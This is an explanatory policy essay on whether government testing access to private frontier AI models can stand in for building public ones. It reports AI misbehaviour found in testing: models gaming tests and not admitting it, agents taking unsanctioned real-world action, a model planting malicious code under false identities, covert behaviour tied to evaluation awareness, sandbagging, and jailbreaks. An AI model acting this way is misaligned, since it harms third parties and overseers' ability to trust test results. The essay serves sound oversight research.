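# Government testing access to private frontier AI models as a substitute for building them

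## What government testers are given and what they need to know

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build them. When public bodies test these models, they usually do so before release. The best-known public testers are the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Both rely on pre-deployment access, which is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its release.

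Governments want this access so that they can understand the systems through their own work with them instead of relying on the developers' accounts. When Britain set up its institute, most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies. Governments and other outsiders could not verify the results, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). People disagree about how far testing solves this problem. Some think current access is enough, while others want testers to have deeper access to the models and the companies. Still others think a state will not properly understand these systems until it trains some of its own in a public lab. Much of the disagreement depends on how developers make a model and how late in the process the testers get involved.

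### How a frontier model is made

The first stage, and historically the most expensive, is pretraining. The developer collects enormous amounts of text, often with images and audio as well. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 12 September, Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, spoke of hundreds of billions or trillions of words. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model, a very large neural network, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a confident and correct prediction (*p* = 0.9) and about 4.6 for a bad miss (*p* = 0.01). After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the learned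 numbers that make it up, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because these all help it predict the next token.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

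Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. The developer typically trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code runs, or another model that imitates people's preferences between answers. Current models get much of their skill at long reasoning and many-step tasks from this stage, as well as much of their manner, including their refusal of dangerous requests. Because training favours whatever scores well, flaws in the grader can teach the model behaviour the developer did not want.

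During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. By comparing them, staff can see when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared. Before release, the developer also adds safeguards. Some, such as trained refusals, are in the model's weights. Others run outside the model, such as filters that scan what users type and what the model answers. Developers can also keep a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, for their own tests.

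By then the company's own employees may have been using the model for some time. This internal deployment needs no launch and no announcement. Staff use new models to write code and run experiments, including experiments that feed into the next model. Release comes later, and for most frontier models it means that customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. (With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights.)

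Government testers usually start near the end of a model's development, between post-training and release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, describes tiers of testing. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. A standard round, in which staff work by hand to draw out a model's abilities, takes one to two weeks. The most thorough round can take several weeks and includes expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes trials of how much the model helps human users. The institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards, and named tight timelines before release as a key challenge.

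It also described a better arrangement than the one it had. Testers would return at intervals over a model's whole life: during training, when a model first overtakes the previous best, and after release, when the developer adds web search, say, or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). So the late entry point is a fact about present practice, and the testers themselves did not regard it as the right one. It has some give in it, too. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers frequently supplied it with versions whose safeguards they had reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

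### How access came to stand in for building

In the spring of 2023 British ministers were talking about national capability more than about testing. Their advisory body, the AI Council, had been pressing them on foundation models, the term then current for large general-purpose models. In *The UK foundation models opportunity*, a briefing for the Council, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) warned that without national capability the government risked a technology gap that would become harder to close. They listed seven things this capability should do, including provide a "proving ground" for rigorous tests of what the models could and could not do, and secure the cutting-edge systems that national security needed. They said the state could own models, get access to them or collaborate, depending on the need.

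On 24 April the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, promised "sovereign" national capabilities and wide adoption of safe models, but did not commit to building a British rival to ChatGPT. The money was for foundation model infrastructure and for procurement by public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Brooks told the Lords committee that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had cost about $100 million to train and develop. The Taskforce's starting budget would therefore have paid for roughly one model of that class, but not for the staff to make it.

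Seven weeks later, the emphasis had moved to safety. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. In the same passage, he described the Taskforce's £100 million as funding for AI safety. Within a week, the government had appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair and made safety research a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit that autumn. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still included a line about the earlier aim of building UK capabilities in foundation models.

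By September the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had made the change explicit, giving its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. It described the companies' promise as "deep model access", more ambitious wording than Sunak had used. It also acknowledged that when Hogarth arrived in June, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the core objective was "state capacity", and described putting national security risks before opportunities as "a sequencing challenge" rather than as a decision against building.

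In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and kept its evaluations and safety research, while the job of "strengthening the UK's capabilities in AI" stayed in the department as a policy function. The UK government said the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems, and that it would *seek* for the institute the access companies had pledged to the Taskforce. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to the Lords committee, justified this on the grounds that governments could make effective policy on AI only if they understood it better than they did.

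Sovereign capability was one of Britain's aims, and it lost ground to testing just as companies pledged access to their models. But no minister had promised a state-built frontier model, and the government did not give the pledges as its reason for the change in any of these statements. It cited risks to national security, the coming summit and the need to stop companies "marking their own homework". The pledges seem to have done more to make a testing body possible than to prevent a state laboratory.

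Building a British model also remained an option, at least formally. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 28 November 2023, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, accepted that the emphasis had shifted towards safety. Asked about a sovereign language model, he saw advantages in principle but wanted to wait for evidence, and pointed out that public investment in computing left Britain free to choose later. The committee's report urged the government to explore how it might acquire such a model and suggested, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that commissioning outside developers might work best. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the idea came up again in a 2026 Lords debate, with the argument that American companies' models might not always be available.

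The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was meant from the start to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and focused it more on the potential of commercial AI, but kept its evaluation work, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). NIST now uses the name CAISSI, though CAISI remains more familiar.

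### Five kinds of knowledge

"Understanding" a model can mean knowing what it can do, how it tends to behave, why it behaves that way, what is coming next, or how such models are made and changed. An argument that works for one of these meanings may fail for another.

A model's capability is the best performance it can reach with competent users and good tools. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported the AI Security Institute's (AISI) finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, work that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed, but if it fails, they may only have prompted it badly. AISI conceded in its early account that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be finding the most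 that a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

Testers need to measure a model's tendencies separately from its abilities, because a model that can deceive its users may rarely do so. This requires measuring how often the model behaves in a given way under conditions close to real use. AISI, for instance, studies whether models recognise that they are being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and change their behaviour. If they do, even a large number of well-behaved answers in a test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

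It is harder to tell from a model's answers why it behaves as it does. Suppose that a model scores poorly on questions about dangerous viruses. It may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it because of its training, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The score could be the same in all three cases, but only the first would be reassuring for long, because an attacker may find a way around a refusal and a sandbagging model can stop at any time. To tell the cases apart, testers may need to examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer) or its training history.

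Governments act slowly, so testers need to know what is coming next. AISI's founding mission was "to minimise surprise", and the government thought it might track developments such as the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones, which could make progress much faster. Tests on a finished model give some warning of that, but the best evidence may be in a model that only the developer's staff are using or in an unfinished training run. Developers' foresight is also limited. Sunak told The New York Times that at a Downing Street meeting in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described a pace of development that was "surprising even to them".

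Understanding how such models are made and changed takes both information and skill. If testers catch a model misleading its users, an official will want to know whether the developer can train the behaviour out, what that would cost, and whether the new training might only teach the model to hide it better. Someone who has run such training and seen it go wrong can better judge the developer's answer. Outsiders often lack even basic information. Hogarth told the Lords committee that, in the case of GPT-4, "we literally do not know what it is trained on".

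It is unclear how much AISI now learns about training. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created, while AISI says that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". These could both be true if the companies discuss their methods in general terms, or on particular safety questions, but withhold the data and recipes behind a given model. Even if AISI does have this access, it relies on the companies' own accounts of their methods, which fall short of first-hand understanding.

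### What it means for access to be a substitute

The UK government's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy introduced a framework for deciding where a country should get the capabilities it needs in an emerging technology. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Own-collaborate-access framework* explains that a country may have some of these capabilities at home, may need partners or outside suppliers for others, and can mix the three. The government has since adopted the framework to guide its plans for each critical technology. One can also apply it to knowledge by asking where a public body could best get each of the five kinds.

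Access substitutes for building, for a given kind of knowledge, if testers can use it to answer the important questions through their own work about as well as they could if their institution also trained models. They must not have to rely on the developer's word for the point that matters, and they must get access early enough and for long enough to make use of it. Access might be enough to learn what a model can do but not how such models are made. A single yes or no for all five kinds of knowledge would hide most of what the two sides disagree about.

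A government that trained its own model would learn what that model can do and how it tends to behave, but it would still have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI for access to learn the same about theirs. Knowledge of how models are made applies more readily across laboratories, though less so if the government's model is much smaller or older than the private ones.

A public lab might also serve economic growth, public services or national independence. Those purposes would need a separate argument, because a government could have good reasons to build a model even if it learned nothing new from doing so.

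## The case that testing access is enough

A minister who hears that a powerful new model is about to be released will want to know whether it could break into a hospital's network or talk a novice through growing a dangerous virus. If the developer has trained it to refuse, the minister will also want to know whether an attacker would need ten minutes or a month to get round the refusal. The answers help the minister decide whether to warn the people who run critical systems, and whether to press the company for better safeguards or try to hold up the release. People who think testing access is enough believe this is most of what a public body needs to know. In their view, why the model gives a particular answer, or what data went into it, matters more to the developer's engineers, who will have to fix it.

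A model's abilities and safeguards both show up in its behaviour, so skilled outsiders can measure them without having built the model. Testing costs far less than building, and one team can test every company's models. A testing body that doesn't build models also has no product of its own to defend. If all of this is true, a government that trains a frontier model pays a great deal for knowledge it already has or doesn't need.

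### How a government test works

Testers want the developer to give them one version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities, and another with the safeguards in place, to see whether they hold. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave test models without guardrails to AISI, along with non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has made similar arrangements with private assessors and has let some of them read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave AISI and CAISI access to its models at various stages of development.

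The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers several kinds of test tasks. Question sets are the quickest to run, and the institute has written more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, which it keeps private. In longer tasks, the model might write a full laboratory protocol, which automated graders score out of ten. A score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential, and staff have tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check the scores. In cybersecurity, a capture-the-flag challenge requires the model to exploit a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A harder test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to chain many such steps together without help.

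Much of the work of testing a model is elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability. Testers write a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and use tools, and then adjust the instructions, the tools and the amount of text the model may produce. AISI would have underestimated one model's ability if it had not spent two weeks improving the scaffold. That work raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, and the new scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

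Evaluators also need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, or roughly 61%. For cyber tasks, the institute asks specialists how much experience a person would need and how long the work would take. Sometimes it tests people directly. In one study, non-experts tried to write protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people in the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean a little over half of the model group did.

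Before they count a success, testers have to check that it was genuine, because a model can appear to finish a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the test. Every model that the AI Security Institute had checked for this kind of cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore now spend much of their time reading step-by-step records of what models did. The Institute also disclosed a more serious problem: during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test environment.

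The results then go to the developer, often while there is still time to change the safeguards. They also go to other parts of the state. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists national security partners and foreign counterparts among the recipients, and says AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes exercises and briefings across government to prepare officials for abilities that models do not yet have. AISI also has a more direct route to the top of government, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has doubled as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

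### What the tests have found

The Trends Report drew on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level, meaning work for someone with less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025 they averaged 50%, and one model had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. Over roughly the same period, success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. Success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60%, although AISI had seen no evidence of models trying this unprompted. A company probably could not have assembled this record, because its rivals do not send it their unreleased models.

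Repeated testing also gives governments some idea of how capabilities will develop. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A government relying on the earlier estimate would have rightly expected improvement but somewhat underestimated its speed.

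The test that drew the most attention was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from the public because of its hacking ability. According to The New York Times, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then gave it ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network mentioned earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

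Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The test is therefore only a rough guide to how reliably the model can succeed, but it did show that the model can, and that may be enough for a minister deciding whether to warn businesses. The larger uncertainty is whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and AISI said it could not be sure. Its simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also expected the model to do better with more than the 100 million tokens it could use on each attempt.

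A later test of the same model suggests that one round of testing before release is not enough. Mythos Preview had failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested a newer checkpoint with the same model name, which solved that range in three of ten attempts and the corporate network in six of ten. This supports AISI's early wish to test a model repeatedly throughout its life, which a developer can allow without the government building its own model.

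In September 2026, AISI tested how GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable public model, tends to behave. OpenAI included the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published at launch. AISI's staff simulated difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. They wanted to see whether Astra would go outside the exercise and mount a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. Other AI models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so no real system was at risk.

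When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects, and in some runs it invented false identities or made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. In a similar test, OpenAI had planted a tempting but forbidden target near a very hard hacking problem, and Astra never attacked the target. Both results can be right, because the temptations were different. But a reader who had only OpenAI's test would have thought better of the model, and this is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for having testers who do not work for the developer.

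It is less clear how far the 12% figure applies to real use. Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected Astra's actions. This kind of evaluation awareness is a problem for nearly every behavioural test. AISI also measured how well Astra could reason without writing anything down, which matters because developers monitor written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that rate only on problems that take under four minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also ran out of time to test whether Astra could use these abilities to evade monitoring during long tasks.

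### Flaws that companies fixed

Testing has led to changes in products as well as informing officials. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user on the web, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But researchers combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and could then take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's summary of the company's account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

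This case supports the argument that testing access is enough. To find the problem, CAISI's staff needed a working copy of the product, knowledge of conventional hacking and enough time to notice that two harmless-looking flaws were dangerous together. They did not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model, and OpenAI knew how to repair the flaws.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work on biological misuse has taken longer. Between May and August 2025, its staff attacked the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while OpenAI worked on them. Beaumont reported that they found dozens of vulnerabilities across this work and a similar project with Anthropic. Some led to universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI also compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known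 jailbreak for the first, but more than seven hours and a new method for the second. AISI credits such progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, and says that some other systems still fall to basic attacks.

The value of these repairs is easy to overstate. Most accounts come from the companies or the institutes, and both would like the collaboration to look worthwhile. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the fixes make attacks take longer without ruling them out. Still, a government that knows which models now take hours rather than minutes to attack knows something useful that it could not have learned by training its own model.

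### Terms, staff and money

American testing now covers most of the country's leading developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST, the agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from different agencies, gives feedback. Any changes companies make to their products as a result are voluntary. The administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, so outsiders cannot tell how early a company must hand over a model or whether it may refuse. CAISI tests models often, with more than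 40 evaluations in total, but that count does not indicate how deep each evaluation went.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the larger of the two, says it has £66 million a year (about $88 million at last May's exchange rate) and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI's annual budget covers testing developers' models and a good deal of safety research, yet it is less than Brooks's figure for the cost of making GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

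That comparison slightly understates the cost of testing. AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and its tests depend on models that private investors have already paid for. Testing is also getting more expensive, because recent models keep improving as testers let them run for longer. Even so, it is hard to imagine testing costing as much as building. A public lab would need its own data, computing power and engineers to reach the frontier, and would then have to pay again to stay there.

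The claim that a testing body has no product to defend also holds up fairly well, though several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after joining. A public lab would have a more direct conflict, because its staff would be judging private models while trying to show that their own was worth the money. But a tester also has an interest to protect, because it needs companies to keep granting it access. AISI has already lost access to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

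### Who knows most about testing

A harder problem for this view is that companies may be better at testing than governments. In July 2026 The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argued that evaluating a model is a technical problem, and that governments have some expertise in it but the private sector has more. The magazine credited both CAISI and AISI with real knowledge.

The Astra tests support this. In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. OpenAI tested whether Astra could by having it attack a widely used web browser, with experts who supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections after 29 hours, and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. OpenAI also estimated that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 hours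 of processor time, counting only the model under attack. Earlier, when OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone trained it to do harm, it asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them. OpenAI explained that few organisations other than major AI laboratories had the equipment and skill to repeat them.

Defenders of access can argue that a government only needs to check the most important results and look where the company has not, as AISI did with the supply-chain test, rather than match the company's whole testing operation. Governments also know things that companies do not, especially about how hostile states and criminals operate, and they can use secret information in their tests. Where governments fall short, hiring more testers and buying more computing power is cheaper than building models. AISI pays most of its staff no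 more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down far larger sums from AI companies. A public lab would have to recruit many more people from the same small pool.

The Economist did not propose that governments build models either. It suggested that industry bodies might carry out the oversight under government supervision, as they do in American finance and electric power. This would bring in the companies' expertise but make the tests somewhat less independent, since the people running them would again have products to defend.

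### Regulators that do not build

Most safety regulators do not make the things they regulate. The US road safety agency buys cars and crash-tests them, and it can learn from the results without manufacturing cars. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines that companies develop and test. Its scientists review the trial data and often redo the analysis.

Medicine is the more helpful comparison for AI, because doctors used many drugs safely for years before anyone could explain how they worked. A well-run trial can show what a drug does to patients without explaining why. If the same is true of models, testers can do without much of the deeper knowledge their critics want them to have.

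One objection is that these regulators have powers that AI testers lack. The FDA can demand a company's full trial data, inspect its factories and keep a drug off the market. Road safety officials can require documents from a manufacturer and order a recall. AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISI's agreements depend on companies' cooperation. An AI company that declines to answer AISI may lose only some goodwill, whereas a carmaker that refuses to answer questions risks its sales.

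The reply is that a legislature can grant those powers without building a laboratory. A law could require developers to submit models for testing, answer questions and wait for the results. The US government has already shown that it can interrupt a release. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic after the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic changed the safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI was only peripherally involved, and argues that the centre has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. If so, CAISI's problem is that the people with power can ignore it, and training a model would not change that.

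I would not want to rest the whole reply on legal powers, though, because they also affect what a regulator can find out.

In Volkswagen's diesel scandal, for example, testing under realistic conditions exposed the problem, but it took legal pressure to get the explanation. For years the company sold cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Outside researchers noticed something was wrong by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without seeing the software, but they could not say why their figures differed from the official ones. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

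The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) missed the danger even though it could have demanded the design details and refused to certify the aircraft. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and key officials did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the change.

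A regulator can hire engineers from industry who have recently designed flight controls, and who might have asked about the single sensor, without building aircraft itself. An FAA that made its own aircraft would still have needed Boeing to tell it what had changed on this one. The case is stronger evidence against relying on tests of a finished product than it is for having governments build models. An ordinary test flight with working sensors would not have revealed the flaw. To find it, someone at the FAA needed an accurate account of the design to understand how the system worked.

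## The case for deeper access instead of public model building

The argument for deeper access to AI models is similar to the one the 737 MAX case suggests. Its supporters accept that testers who only send prompts and read answers will miss things, including important ones. But the missing facts are about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a public lab that built its own models would not uncover them.

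Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes this argument most insistently. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote it with AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Apollo is concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can also deceive people might behave well until its release and differently afterwards. Apollo and OpenAI found a hint of this in OpenAI's o3, which acted covertly almost twice as often after researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning. Testers with black-box access, who see only a model's outputs, cannot repeat that experiment. They may be able to read the model's reasoning, but they cannot edit it. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result.

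At a minimum, Apollo wants testers to have the raw chain of thought, a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the ability to fine-tune it, and its activations. In some of its own tests, Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness, so that the model mistakes the test for real use. Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do this too. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. The rule wouldn't have to be rewritten as methods improve, but a company that never looks inside its model wouldn't have to let outsiders do so either.

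In the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues made this argument before these models existed. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, summarise the paper's objections to black-box testing: testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their habits influence which ones they try, and they may misjudge what caused an answer if they know nothing of the model's design. Casper also co-authored two papers from January 2026 that turned these objections into detailed proposals. Two of Apollo's staff worked on one of those papers, whose lead author is at AVERI. Because these people are closely connected and are developing one idea, their agreement counts for less than it would if they had reached it separately.

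None of these writers recommends a public lab or argues against one. Their case for deeper access becomes a case against building only if companies will grant that access and testers can make good use of it.

### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways access can be deeper: testers can do more with the model, the developer can tell them more about it, and they can have more time. The paper combines these into three access levels.

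At the lowest level, AL1, testers have black-box access, but to much more than the commercial product. They get the chain of thought, a helpful-only model and checkpoints from training, and they can switch the safety filters on and off. This lets them do things that customers can't, such as tell whether the model is refusing to answer or doesn't know the answer. The developer also tells them which topics it left out of the training data, how its filters work, and whether its own tests gave conflicting results. OpenAI, for example, told METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones, a statement that a tester at AL1 would have to take on trust.

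AL2 adds grey-box access, meaning some of the model's internal signals. Among these are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose that a model gives one particular dangerous reply to a question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can feed in the reply and read off how likely the model was to produce each token of it:

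log *p*(reply) = Σ log *p*(token | question and earlier tokens)

If a reply has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the whole reply has a probability of 0.0001, which the tester learns from a single pass through the model. The method works only for replies the tester has thought to write down, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways. Still, Charnock and colleagues expect it to give more precise estimates with fewer samples.

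Testers at AL2 can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which helps them interpret the low score on dangerous viruses. If a few correct examples raise the score by more than they could plausibly have taught, the model probably already had the knowledge. Developers also describe their internal evaluations in detail at this level. Testers can see how the safety filters respond to each prompt, so they no longer have to guess which layer of protection stopped them.

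AL3 is white-box access, which covers the model's full internal workings. Testers can read and change its activations while it runs, which lets them look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming or has recognised a test. They also get gradients, which show how a small change in the input or in the model's internal numbers would change the output. A tester trying to break a safeguard can use the gradients to search for an attack that works, whereas a tester at AL1 would have to keep guessing. Testers can also choose both the examples used in fine-tuning and the formula it minimises. The developer gives them full reports and transcripts from its own tests, along with a detailed breakdown of the training data.

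Testers get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Deeper access can save a little time, because log-probabilities reduce the number of samples a tester needs, but it mostly takes more time to use. Information about a model also doesn't replace access to it. Charnock and colleagues think that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, would be very hard to find from outside, even for someone who had the whole training dataset.

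Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. Apollo's minimum requires more access because it includes activations, which are available in full only at AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The evidence that it works came from models whose weights anyone can download.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

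A tester with access to all of a model's activations could still know nothing about a stronger model that the company's staff already use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outsiders examine the whole company, including its internal deployments, security and safety decisions. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

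| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, plus the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take great skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; a company's selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
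| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access, training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

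The levels differ mainly in how far auditors have to take the company's word. At AAL-1 they largely accept it. At AAL-2 they rerun some of the company's evaluations to check the results, and compare the statistical fingerprints of the model they tested and the model customers use. At AAL-3 they follow training runs and release decisions as they happen. At AAL-4, which draws on arms control, they assume that the company is trying to cheat them. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need checks of this kind to trust each other in an agreement on AI safety.

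The two scales overlap but don't match exactly. AAL-1 includes the raw scores behind a model's choice of tokens, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. The bigger difference is that from AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also see training logs and computing records, and so would learn something about how the company makes its models and what it is making next. Charnock and colleagues' access levels mostly help a public body learn what a finished model can do and why it behaves as it does.

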